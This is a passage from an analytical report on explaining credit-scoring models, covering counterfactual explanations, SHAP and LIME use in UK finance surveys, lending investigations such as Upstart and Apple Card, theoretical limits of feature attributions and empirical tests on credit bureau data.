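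The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, so the 2026 date is no longer reliable.

### Counterfactual explanations

The Court's suggestion about changes in a person's data describes a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think such an explanation may suit laypeople better than a technical account. Their example is a mortgage that the bank would have approved if the applicant's average debt had been 15% lower.

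To find a counterfactual, a program searches for the synthetic applicant *x′* who is closest to the real applicant *x* and whose score reaches the pass mark *t*:

$$x^{*}=\underset{x'}{\arg\min}\; D(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\ge t$$

The earlier example with two features shows how a counterfactual differs from SHAP. The applicant scored 0.30, and would score 0.60 with a good income, 0.70 with low debt and 0.80 with both. Changing the pass mark can change her counterfactual but not her SHAP attributions. In the table, each feature can take only the two values from the example.

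| Pass mark | Changes that would reverse the refusal |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | Low debt alone, or good income alone |
| 0.65 | Low debt alone |
| 0.75 | Low debt and good income together |

A counterfactual is easier to check than an attribution, because anyone with access to the model can enter the altered application and see whether it passes, without choosing reference data or fitting a straight line. Checking that the change is the smallest possible is harder, because it requires a search through all the alternatives and a measure of distance. As with LIME, somebody has to decide how many dollars of income are equivalent to a year of credit history.

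Counterfactuals also fit European law better than Regulation B. A US notice must give the principal reasons, and both official methods for identifying them compare the applicant with other people. At a pass mark of 0.55, a lender could truthfully tell the applicant that a good income would have secured the loan. But debt lowered her score more, so a notice that mentioned only income would omit what SHAP ranks as the main reason.

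A dishonest lender can exploit this freedom to choose. If either a lower debt or a different postcode would have reversed a refusal, the lender can mention only the debt. That explanation would be true, and running the model on the application with the lower debt would confirm it. An auditor would have to look for other counterfactuals to discover the omission.

Even an honest lender can hide important factors by trying to be helpful. Applicants can't act on advice to become younger or to erase last year's missed payments, so it makes sense to search only for changes they can make. But a model could then reject people because of their age, and the explanation would never mention it.

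## How lenders use explanations in practice

Little is public about how lenders use SHAP and LIME. The evidence is mainly surveys in which firms describe their own practices, some case reports, and a handful of investigations that dealt more with discrimination than with explanations.

### SHAP in British finance

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) gives the clearest figures. The Bank ran the survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, and 118 firms responded. They included 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks operating in Britain, as well as non-bank lenders, investment firms and payment companies.

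Three quarters of respondents already used AI, and 81% of those firms used some method to explain it. Feature importance, a general ranking of a model's inputs, was the most popular method at 72%, followed by SHAP at 64%. Over half of the firms used three or more methods. The published discussion has no figure for LIME.

The Bank does not state whether the 64% refers to all AI-using firms, which would mean about 57 of the 118 respondents used SHAP, or only to those with an explainability method, which would mean about 46. The two leading categories may also overlap, because a firm can rank features by averaging the size of their SHAP attributions over many applicants. A firm that did this could have selected both categories for a single calculation.

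These are percentages of firms, so a bank that once tried SHAP on a fraud model counts as much as one that runs it on every refused loan. The survey also covered more than lending. Operations and IT accounted for 22% of reported uses of AI, retail banking for 11% and general insurance for 10%. The most common type of model was gradient boosting, with 32% of uses. It builds a tree ensemble one tree at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. TreeSHAP's speed on such models may partly explain SHAP's popularity.

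The Bank did not publish the wording of its question about explainability, and its results don't show who read the explanations or whether anyone tested them. The metrics firms most often reported using to monitor their models were accuracy and related measures (88% of AI-using firms), operational efficiency (74%), and robustness and stability (72%). These all concern the model's performance, so a firm could track them all without noticing that its explanations were wrong.

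The survey also asked respondents how well their firm understood the AI it used, whether built in-house or bought. Among firms that used AI or planned to, 46% reported only a partial understanding and 34% a complete one. The Bank attributes this largely to models bought from other companies. It does not break the answers down by explainability method, so readers can't tell from them whether SHAP improved understanding.

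A fourth edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), appeared on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, 105 of which completed the full questionnaire. The share using AI had risen to 86%, although the regulators warned that changes in the sample and scope limit comparisons with earlier years. DIGIT reports no new figure for SHAP, and the old one may no longer hold, especially as generative AI now makes up 56% of reported systems and firms typically apply SHAP to models with a fixed list of inputs.

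In the 2026 survey, other companies supplied 39% of all reported systems and 53% of those that firms considered highly material. Of the respondents, 34% cited limited transparency as a constraint on using external systems. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a *Financial Times* report on the survey, adds that only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of these systems. Some 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances.

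A bank can run SHAP on a supplier's model if it can submit as many synthetic applicants as it likes. If the supplier instead delivers a score with the reasons already attached, the bank may have no way to check the explanation it passes on. The supplier has a motive to make the model look good, and the bank could send out false reasons in good faith.

### What bank executives would accept

FT Longitude, a research company owned by the *Financial Times*, surveyed 300 banking executives in 31 countries in June and July 2026, with sponsorship from Microsoft and the software company SAS. In the fuller paraphrase of its question about black boxes, from *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026), 63% would be willing to use a model with little or no transparency if it offered "better performance, returns or liquidity" than an explainable alternative. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives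 Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* reports only that they would "consider" less transparent AI, which is a weaker commitment.

The question is hypothetical in either wording, and it doesn't mention explainers. An executive whose bank runs SHAP on a tree ensemble might regard that model as the black box or as the explainable alternative, so the 63% doesn't measure distrust in SHAP or indifference to it. It does suggest that many executives would demand less than the waiver proposed by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, which requires a less explainable model to be unambiguously and significantly better. Returns and liquidity benefit the bank, but a refused applicant gets a worse explanation and no benefit in exchange.

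Only 18% of the same executives said their banks had fully operational governance processes for AI models, and 26% said they had no dedicated policy on AI model risk, according to Gibson. Both articles report that 92% knew of at least one model outside formal governance, but Gibson describes these as large language models and EconoTimes as AI models in general. The difference matters because an unapproved chatbot that drafts emails poses a much smaller problem for applicants than an unapproved credit model. SAS sells software for governing models, so it stands to gain from a survey that finds weak governance.

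*An eye on AI in financial services*, the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of another global survey, lists lack of explainability among the top-ranked risks. Executives can see opacity as a major risk and still accept an opaque model if it earns enough.

### A case report from insurance

Surveys can't show what a firm does with SHAP values once it has them, but Fritz-Morgenthal, Hein and Papenbrock (2022) appear to offer a case that can in *Financial Risk Management and Explainable, Trustworthy, Responsible AI*. In their introduction, they announce a credit risk model at a major European insurance group and say the model's builders used SHAP to make it transparent.

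The section on the case describes a demonstration from FIN-TECH, an EU-funded training programme on financial technology for supervisors and companies, and contains no insurer's data, customers or refusals. The original dataset was small, so a team repeated the exercise on loan data from Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, to see whether the method could handle realistic volumes. This is evidence that SHAP can run at scale on credit data, but not that an insurer relied on it. The only project by an insurer that the paper identifies, from Munich Re Markets, is about building investment portfolios.

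The demonstration still helps show what developers want from SHAP. The program computes attributions for every borrower, then clusters borrowers with similar attributions. Two people with different incomes and debts can end up in the same cluster if the model scored them for much the same reasons. A cluster split almost evenly between predicted defaults and non-defaults may point to a fault in the model. Borrowers on the border between clusters also deserve a closer look, because the reasons for their scores are less clear-cut. The paper also suggests training a separate, simpler model for each cluster.

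All of this depends on the attributions being faithful, which Fritz-Morgenthal and colleagues do not test. They offer several partly provocative definitions of an "explained" model, and a false but convincing explanation would satisfy two of them. One says a model is explained once its audience feels able to explain its decisions to others. The other says the explanation should increase trust and so speed up adoption.

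They are more careful about SHAP itself. They describe it as an additional model with its own risks and costs, report that strongly correlated features can make its results unstable, and note that someone could game it "theoretically, at an additional effort". They worked for Bain & Company, Ernst & Young and NVIDIA at the time. NVIDIA makes graphics processors, which the demonstration used to speed up its calculations, so the paper is partly an advertisement for the workflow it describes.

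### From attribution to refusal letter

Fritz-Morgenthal and colleagues list eight audiences for an explanation, from the people who build the model to the customers it scores. They believe developers and validators can read SHAP output as it stands, and that most other staff could learn to. For customers, they think it may be enough to mention the most important variables or what the customer could improve.

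Somebody therefore has to turn attributions into words. US lenders commonly do this with reason codes, which are standard phrases attached to the factors in a model. In the invented example below, a model estimates an applicant's probability of default at 22%, and the lender refuses anyone above 15%. The reference applicants' average score corresponds to a probability of 10%. SHAP divides the gap between 22% and 10%, which is 0.93 in log odds, among six features.

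| Feature | Attribution | Reason code |
|---|---|---|
| Share of card limits in use | +0.30 | Balances too high relative to limits |
| Time since last missed payment | +0.25 | Recent missed payment |
| Accounts opened in the past year | +0.18 | Too much recent credit activity |
| Credit enquiries in the past six months | +0.17 | Too much recent credit activity |
| Income | +0.13 | Income too low for amount requested |
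| Age of oldest account | −0.10 | None, because it lowered the risk |

If the lender ranks features individually, the main reason for the refusal is high card balances. But two of the features share the reason code for recent credit activity, and together they contribute 0.35. If the lender adds them up before ranking, recent credit activity becomes the main reason. The model, the reference data and the attributions are the same in both cases. Only the rule for combining codes, which a member of staff wrote, has changed.

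There are good arguments for adding up the attributions of related features. New accounts and credit enquiries, for example, tend to go together, and an applicant gains little from seeing nearly the same reason twice. If the attributions are kept separate, a developer could also push a factor off the list of main reasons by splitting it into five similar features.

The applicant then receives a letter with a few brief reasons and no numbers. She cannot tell that recent credit activity only narrowly outranked her card balances, that her oldest account counted in her favour, or who the lender compared her with. If she phones the lender, the employee who answers may see only the codes for the same reasons.

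A validator inside the lender can see the full table and confirm that the attributions add up to 0.93. That check can catch a programming error, but it is weak evidence of honesty, because SHAP attributions always add up. To find out whether the letter gives the right reasons, the validator would have to recompute the attributions on the deployed model, question the choice of reference data and inspect the rule that produced the codes. A lender could hide an awkward reason by changing that rule, without altering the SHAP attributions.

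### Upstart

Outside investigators can sometimes demand more than a validator's table. In the best-known inquiries into algorithmic lending, they focused on who got credit and on what terms.

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, requested quotes from Upstart, an online lending platform that considers applicants' education. Its hypothetical applicants differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid about $3,500 more over a five-year loan than a graduate of New York University. In effect, the group did by hand what an explainer does with synthetic applicants. The group didn't need Upstart's co-operation, but a comparison of so few schools can't show how the model treats Black applicants in general.

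Later that year, Upstart agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending model. The monitor published four reports between 2021 and 2024. Using information that Upstart supplied, it compared outcomes across racial groups, looked for inputs that might serve as proxies, and searched for alternative models with smaller disparities. It found that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white applicants and identified alternatives that would narrow the gap. The two sides never agreed on how much predictive accuracy a lender should have to give up for such an alternative.

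These findings did not rest on SHAP or LIME. The monitor could measure approval rates without any explanation of the model's decisions, so a manipulated explainer could not have prevented the findings. The monitorship also does not establish that the reasons Upstart's lending partners gave to individual applicants were faithful to the model.

### Apple Card

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. He said customer service staff could only blame the algorithm. The New York State Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry into Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card.

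The Department analysed underwriting data for nearly 400,000 applicants from New York, reviewed the bank's records and interviewed witnesses. In March 2021 it reported no evidence of unlawful discrimination against women, but it criticised poor customer service and a lack of transparency. For the individual complaints it examined, the bank could identify factors such as credit scores, debt and income. Spouses who share their finances can have different credit records, so a gap between their limits does not by itself prove bias.

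Explanations played a larger part here than in the Upstart case, because the reasons the bank gave helped resolve individual complaints. The Department based its conclusion about discrimination on a comparison of how the bank had treated men and women with similar credit characteristics, rather than on SHAP or LIME. That test would work equally well if the bank's explanations were poor.

### Earnest

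The Massachusetts case against Earnest, a student loan company, came closest to testing explanations. In July 2025, Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement over the company's underwriting, including its use of AI models.

The Attorney General alleged that Earnest failed to test its models for discriminatory effects. One model used the average default rate at an applicant's school, which allegedly put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. A separate rule automatically refused certain applicants because of their immigration status. Investigators could identify both problems from the inputs and written rules, without an explainer.

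The allegations also covered adverse action notices that did not give applicants accurate reasons, so a lender can face enforcement over the accuracy of its stated reasons as well as the fairness of its decisions. But the Attorney General did not accuse Earnest of tampering with SHAP or LIME. Wrong reasons can also result from a crude list of codes, a careless process or a poorly recorded human decision.

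### No documented case of manipulation

No regulator, court or researcher appears to have publicly documented a financial firm manipulating the output of SHAP or LIME. In the known demonstrations, researchers built the deceptive models themselves in the laboratory.

How reassuring this is depends on how likely an outsider would be to notice. Suppose that *m* firms manipulate their explanations and that each has an independent chance *q* of being publicly exposed. The probability that no case comes to light is

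$$P(\text{no known case})=(1-q)^m$$

If there were ten such firms and each had a 5% chance of exposure, the probability that none would be exposed is 60%, so we would expect an empty record. If the chance of exposure were 30%, that probability would fall to 3%, and the empty record would be strong evidence that there were fewer than ten such firms. Nobody has measured *q*, the chance of exposure, but there are several reasons to think it is low.

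Applicants can't check the reasons in their letters. Investigators mainly compared outcomes for Upstart and Apple Card, and a firm could pass such a test while misstating its reasons to individuals. Bank examiners have more access, but US examination findings are generally confidential, so an examiner could find a manipulated explanation and have it corrected without the public hearing of it. The surveys rely on firms' own answers, and no firm is likely to admit deceiving its regulator.

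Even an investigator with full access might struggle to identify manipulation, because a lender might try several sets of reference data, or several rules for combining reason codes, and keep the version that produces the least embarrassing letters. Each version could be defensible on its own, so proving intent would probably take internal messages or a whistleblower as well as the code.

Elaborate manipulation may also be rare, because it requires skilled staff, who might talk, and leaves traces in software that a court could order the firm to hand over. Few outsiders ask for SHAP values, so a lender with something to hide has little need to manipulate the explainer when it can word its letters vaguely. Lenders would have more reason to do so if supervisors began to rely on SHAP as proof that a model is fair.

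## Mathematical and conceptual limits of feature attributions

Even an honest lender that computes SHAP values exactly may be unable to use them to tell an applicant whether a higher income would have raised her score, or whether the refusal was a mistake. Several mathematical results explain why, and they don't depend on any particular dataset, although each makes assumptions about the model or about who can question it.

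### Predicting the effect of a small change

A negative SHAP attribution for income does not imply that earning a little more would help an applicant, though the applicant may well read it that way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average reference score. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, but LIME is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it.

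The problem appears in two hypothetical models that each score applicants on income alone. The applicant earns $40,000, and the reference data consists of two people, who earn $30,000 and $60,000.

| Income | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 (reference) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| **$40,000 (applicant)** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $45,000 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| $60,000 (reference) | 0.80 | 0.60 |

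The average reference score is 0.60 in both models, so SHAP gives income an attribution of −0.10 in both. But an extra $5,000 would raise the applicant's score in model A and lower it in model B. If model A gave the $60,000 earner 0.60 instead of 0.80, income's attribution in that model would be zero, even though the score would still rise with income throughout.

The general proof works in the same way. An attribution depends partly on the scores of reference applicants who are far from the person being explained. By adjusting those distant scores, one can build a model that behaves in any chosen way near the applicant and still has any chosen attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues then consider somebody who has to decide, from the attribution alone, which of two local behaviours a model has, such as a rising or a falling score. For each behaviour, take the probability that this person answers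 correctly in the least favourable case. The theorem states that

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

where the two terms are those probabilities. Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½, so no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to do better.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that some of the reference data lies outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes a class of models rich enough to combine any local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere, which includes neural networks of reasonable size. Tree ensembles produce steps instead of slopes, so the theorem does not strictly cover them, but a tree could return every score in the table above. Linear models are too simple to qualify, and anyone who knows the applicant's value and the reference average can work out a linear model's coefficient from the attribution.

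This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't measure how often the inference fails in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also analysed a family of simple curves and showed that the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and a half of the time. They then trained small neural networks on eight standard datasets, one of them about credit approval, and used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. SHAP did little better than guessing in almost all of these experiments. LIME and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular data, probably because they use only the model's behaviour near the input being explained.

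A lender can avoid part of the problem by building a model whose score never falls as income rises. The direction of income's effect is then known before anyone computes an attribution. But an attribution of zero still wouldn't mean that income had no effect, as with the altered model A.

The more general remedy is to query the model directly. A single query with the income raised by $5,000 shows whether the extra money would help. Broader questions take more queries. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 evaluations are needed to test, with over 90% sensitivity, whether a model responds to 5% changes in a group of ten features, provided there is a known limit on how sharply the model's output can change. A lender or an examiner could run that many in a short time, but an applicant has no access to the model.

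### Decisive features with an attribution of zero

Researchers have separately studied whether a feature mattered to a decision at all. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) call a set of features sufficient if fixing them at the applicant's values guarantees the same outcome, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any of its features were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

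SHAP can assign zero importance to a relevant feature and all the importance to an irrelevant one. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) illustrates this with a two-feature model, which is easy to adapt to lending. Suppose a bank gives every new customer the same score, uses income only to score existing customers, and sets the pass mark at 0.55.

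| | Good income | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| **New customer** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Existing customer** | 0.60 | 0.20 |

A bank refuses a new customer with a good income. It would have accepted her as an existing customer, and no change in her income would have made any difference, so her status as a new customer is the only relevant feature. The reference data contain the four combinations of customer status and income level in equal numbers, with an average score of 0.45. Setting status to "new customer" before setting income raises the average score from 0.45 to 0.50, while setting it after income lowers the score from 0.55 to 0.50. SHAP averages these two changes, which cancel, so it attributes 0 to her status and +0.05 to her income. A lender looking for negative attributions to put in the refusal letter would not find any.

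Marques-Silva and Huang give the example of a decision tree with four yes-no features, in which the only irrelevant feature has an attribution of 0.17 and each of the three relevant ones has −0.12. They also checked all 65,534 non-constant yes-no functions of four such features. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible inputs. The rate for any single decision is lower. Counted by input, the misranking occurred about 10% of the time, and an irrelevant feature ranked first less than 0.2% of the time. Credit models are not a random draw from all possible functions, so these percentages don't estimate how often misranking occurs in lending.

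The problem also occurs beyond tiny examples. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, identified the basic failures, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the misranking can occur in yes-no functions with any number of variables. Létoffé and colleagues add examples with continuous features and smoothly changing scores.

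One reply is that attribution and relevance measure different things, so a disagreement between them doesn't prove either wrong. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that a measure of importance has failed if it gives zero to a feature of "paramount importance" and its largest value to a feature that doesn't help explain the prediction. It also notes that earlier researchers justified Shapley values by claiming that features without influence would get zero.

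The Shapley rule guarantees a zero attribution only for features that don't affect the score in any combination it considers. Income affects the score of existing customers, so its attribution of +0.05 is consistent with the rule. The attribution correctly describes how this applicant differs from the average, but it is a poor explanation of why the bank refused her.

Another reply is to change the comparison, but this works only for some comparison customers. If the bank compares the new customer with an accepted existing customer who has the same good income and scores 0.60, SHAP assigns −0.10 to being new and 0 to income, which is sensible. If the existing customer instead has a higher income and scores 0.80, SHAP assigns −0.20 to being new and −0.10 to income. The letter may then list income as a second reason, even though no income would have changed the new customer's score.

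Létoffé and colleagues prefer to keep the Shapley formula and change the game to which it applies. Their version does not use average scores. It gives a set of features a value of 1 if the set is sufficient for the outcome and 0 if it isn't:

$$v_a(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the example, being new gets 1 and income gets 0. In general, a feature gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. But the attributions no longer show how far a feature moved the score, or in which direction.

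Sufficiency is also hard to establish for a complex model, because it is a claim about every possible input. For such a model, the researchers' tool, nuSHAP, checks sufficiency only on a sample, so a set of features that passes may fail on other inputs. When the researchers compared the top five features chosen by nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, they found "essentially no correlation". But in their table, average agreement on a scale from 0 to 1 ranged from 0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on a small dataset of flowers. Low agreement doesn't show which tool is better, since the two measure different things by design.

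### No single correct explanation

The new customer now has several explanations for one refusal. Depending on the comparison, her income counted slightly in her favour, counted against her, or didn't count. These results are all exact, but they answer different questions. More computing power would not help anyone choose between them, because the model does not determine which question to ask.

Overlapping features cause a further difficulty, even when everyone agrees on the question. Suppose a lender records both income and average monthly deposits, which carry nearly the same information. Two training runs may produce equally accurate models, one relying mainly on income and the other mainly on deposits. A faithful ranking puts income first for one model and deposits first for the other, while a stable ranking is the same for both. A complete ranking, in the sense used here, places one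 feature above the other, with no ties allowed. No ranking can therefore be faithful, stable and complete at once.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves this for any type of model, as long as equally good models can disagree in this way. The core argument takes four lines, and the proof has been verified with the proof checker Lean. A lender can avoid the problem by reporting a tie, or by explaining only the model it currently uses and accepting that the main reason may change after retraining. Experiments are needed to measure how much explanations vary on real credit data.

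### Explanations from an opposing party

This ambiguity is a nuisance when the provider and the recipient of an explanation want the same thing. A developer looking for a bug, for example, can try several explainers and keep whichever one helps. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the ambiguity becomes a fundamental problem when provider and recipient have opposed interests. Their argument can be set out as four premises.

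1. The provider would rather not give the recipient grounds to challenge the decision.
2. The same decision has many defensible explanations, and there is no agreed truth against which to compare them.
3. The provider controls the model, the explainer and its settings.
4. The recipient cannot tell whether the provider chose an explanation because it was informative or because it was convenient.

The provider can therefore pick the explanation that suits it best without stating anything false. The recipient then can't rely on the explanation to reveal discrimination or error, although the law requires explanations largely for that purpose.

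The first premise is only partly true of a refused loan. A bank loses business when it turns away people who would have repaid, so it has some reason to find its own mistakes. But if the applicant suspects discrimination, an informative explanation could become evidence against the bank, and she has no way of knowing which situation she is in.

The second premise holds to a surprising extent. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated credit files, a lender that could pick between two reasonable comparison groups case by case could choose which main reason to give about a third of refused applicants. The third premise holds under most current rules, which let the lender choose the settings. The fourth holds for an applicant whose letter contains a few phrases and no numbers.

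The best response is to stop lenders from choosing how to explain each decision. A supervisor could prescribe the explainer, its version and the comparison group, and require every lender to use them for every applicant. Alternatively, a lender could commit to its settings in advance and prove cryptographically that it had kept to them. The prescribed method wouldn't need to be uniquely correct, since accounting standards aren't either and they still stop firms from reporting whichever profit figure they prefer.

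This reply defeats the part of the third premise about settings, but the lender still chooses the model. If several models predict default equally well, the lender can deploy the one whose prescribed explanations look most innocent. Bordt and colleagues accept that neither explainers nor regulation can fully remove this discretion, and they conclude that anyone unwilling to grant it must forbid black boxes and favour interpretable or otherwise constrained models. They describe post hoc explanations as "pointless or even harmful" in adversarial contexts, which is fair where the lender picks the settings but goes too far where the rules are fixed and an examiner can inspect the model.

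### Checking explanations for consistency

Applicants might try to expose a false explanation by pooling the explanations and decisions they received. If LIME's linear approximation for one applicant implies that a very similar applicant should have been approved, but the lender refused that second applicant, the explanation conflicts with the lender's decision. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculate how much data this check requires in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*.

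They treat a local explanation as a simple rule *g<sub>x</sub>* together with a region *R<sub>x</sub>* around the applicant in which the rule is supposed to match the model *f*. The explanation's error is the share of people in that region for whom the two disagree:

$$L(E,f,x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\bigl[g_x(x')\neq f(x')\,\big|\,x'\in R_x\bigr]$$

Here *E* is the explainer and μ is the distribution of applicants. The auditor receives a random sample of applicants with their decisions and explanations, and has to estimate how many explanations have an error above some tolerance. The auditor cannot invent applicants or look inside the model.

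If a region contains only one sampled applicant, an auditor cannot tell a genuine explanation from a made-up one, as long as both match the decision on that applicant. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor needs more cases as the regions shrink, and that auditing is possible when the regions are reasonably large.

Regions shrink quickly as features are added. As a rough illustration, suppose a region takes in the closest fifth of applicants on each feature and the features are independent. With two features, it contains 4% of applicants, so a sample of 1,000 would include about 40 neighbours. With ten, it contains about one applicant in ten million. Real credit features are correlated, which makes neighbours less rare, but lenders often use far more than ten features. A single applicant has only one decision and one explanation, with no others to compare them to. Bhattacharjee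 and von Luxburg think that even groups organised by campaigners could never audit explanations this way in typical high-dimensional settings.

The result covers LIME but not SHAP, because SHAP specifies neither a region nor a rule for predicting other people's decisions. SHAP therefore gives applicants even less to check than LIME does.

The obstacle comes from the auditor's limited access. An examiner who can submit synthetic applicants to the model can create as many neighbours as needed, so Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg recommend an independent auditor with greater access. They consider a small error necessary but not sufficient for trust, because an explanation can match the model closely and still mislead in other ways.

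### Whether the refusal was a mistake

Even if the lender is honest and the explanation is faithful, the applicant may still want to know whether the decision was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines what the popular methods LIME, counterfactual explanations and Anchors can contribute to answering that question. Anchors finds a rule, such as "long loan and low balance", under which the model almost always gives the same decision.

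Let *p(x)* be the true probability that someone with features *x* repays, *p̂(x)* the model's estimate and τ the approval threshold. The lender approves the loan if *p̂(x)* exceeds τ. The decision is correct, given those features, if *p(x)* is on the same side of τ as *p̂(x)*.

An applicant cannot observe *p*, but may have sound intuitions about it, for instance that a higher income never makes repayment less likely. If LIME reports that the model does the opposite near the applicant, that looks like an error. The theorem on LIME states exactly what follows. Let π be a random synthetic applicant, with independently drawn features, who always lies within a distance ε of the real one. Let *g* be LIME's linear model, and let *w<sub>k</sub>* be its coefficient for feature *k*. Suppose that *p* never falls as feature *k* rises, but that *w<sub>k</sub>* is negative. If

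$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g(\pi)-\hat p(\pi))^2\bigr]<\operatorname{Var}(w_k\pi_k)$$

then *p̂(x)* ≠ *p(x)* for at least one *x* within ε of the applicant. The same holds with the directions reversed.

To prove this, suppose the model is correct everywhere in the neighbourhood. Its estimates then never fall as feature *k* rises, while LIME's line slopes down. The non-decreasing function closest to a falling line is a constant, so the average squared error must be at least the variance on the right-hand side. A smaller error therefore contradicts the assumption.

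The conclusion is weak because it shows only that some estimate near the applicant is off, and nearly every model has such errors. The theorems on the other two methods are slightly stronger. If an applicant and her counterfactual lie within ε of each other and should get the same decision, then at least one decision within that distance is wrong. The same follows when an Anchors rule conflicts with a sound human rule, provided the two rules overlap enough. Neither theorem identifies whose decision is wrong.

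Freiesleben and colleagues use counterexamples to show that the wrong decision may be about someone other than the applicant. The table adapts their model. A single feature *x*, between 0 and 1, equals the true probability of repayment, and the pass mark is 0.5. The model's estimate is 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5 and 2 − 2*x* otherwise.

| True probability | Model's estimate | Decision | Correct? |
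|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Yes |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | No |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Yes |
| 0.85 | 0.30 | Refuse | No |

The first applicant learns that someone almost identical would have been approved, but the error is in that approval. The last two applicants receive the same LIME line, 2 − 2*x*, which fits the model perfectly around each of them. One decision is right and the other is wrong, so the explanation cannot be used to tell which is which.

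Freiesleben and colleagues found a similar conflict in a decision tree trained on 800 German credit records. The tree refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME likewise gave the loan amount a positive coefficient. However, the tree was deliberately overfitted and only 68% accurate, slightly worse than approving everyone.

None of the theorems concerns SHAP. Freiesleben and colleagues expect their conclusion to extend to other explainers but have not proved that it does. They recommend three other kinds of evidence for an applicant who wants to overturn a decision.

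The first is disagreement among equally good models. If three out of ten such models would approve an applicant and seven would refuse her, at least three are wrong, whichever decision is correct. A model drawn at random from the group therefore has an estimated chance of at least 30% of giving the wrong decision for her.

The second is a mistake in the data, which applicants could find if they could see their records and query the model with corrected values. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. For example, a credit file might contain a stranger's default. If a smaller debt would also have reversed the refusal, the explanation might mention only the debt, and the applicant would not learn about the default.

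The third is new information that the model did not use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. The lender then has to judge how much this information changes the odds of repayment, usually without a model that can use it.

All three require the lender to do more than run an explainer, whether by training extra models, opening its records or reviewing cases by hand. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that lender and applicant both want correct decisions, and they leave open who should supply the evidence when the lender is unwilling to.

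## Tests of accuracy and stability on credit data

Mathematical results show that SHAP and LIME can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive, but they don't show how often this happens on real credit files. To investigate, researchers have run both methods on loan data and found that the accuracy and stability of the explanations depend heavily on how many features the model has and on small decisions by the analyst.

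### Whether the stated reasons matter to the model

The most detailed evaluation is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), produced by FinRegLab, a US non-profit that tests financial technology, with two Stanford professors. It used credit bureau records of about 650,000 people who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. In the half kept for testing, 15% of borrowers with a known outcome defaulted within two years.

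The team trained two simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, on 44 features, and two complex ones, a tree ensemble and a larger neural network, on 652. They drew 3,000 applicants at random from those with more than a 10% chance of default according to the tree ensemble, and treated them as refused. They then used nine explanation tools to list four features behind each refusal, since US notices typically give about four reasons. Five of the tools came from software companies, and the team ran the other four itself using free software. Six of the nine used SHAP and three used LIME.

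Nobody knows the true reasons for a black-box model's score, so the team compared the tools with one another and with features picked at random. The first test looks for another applicant who closely matches the refused person on the four listed features. Suppose these are high card balances, a recent missed payment, several new accounts and a short credit history. If the model would approve someone else with the same four problems, something not on the list must have mattered. The second test changes the four features, in the applicant's favour where possible, and checks whether predicted risk falls below the 10% limit. A good list scores low on the first test and high on the second.

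| How the four features were chosen | Complex models: matching applicants approved | Complex models: refusals reversed | Logistic regression: matching applicants approved | Logistic regression: refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest risk-raising attributions | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On the complex models, these SHAP lists did far better than chance, while the LIME lists did only slightly better. Changing the features on the LIME lists even raised predicted risk by an average of one percentage point.

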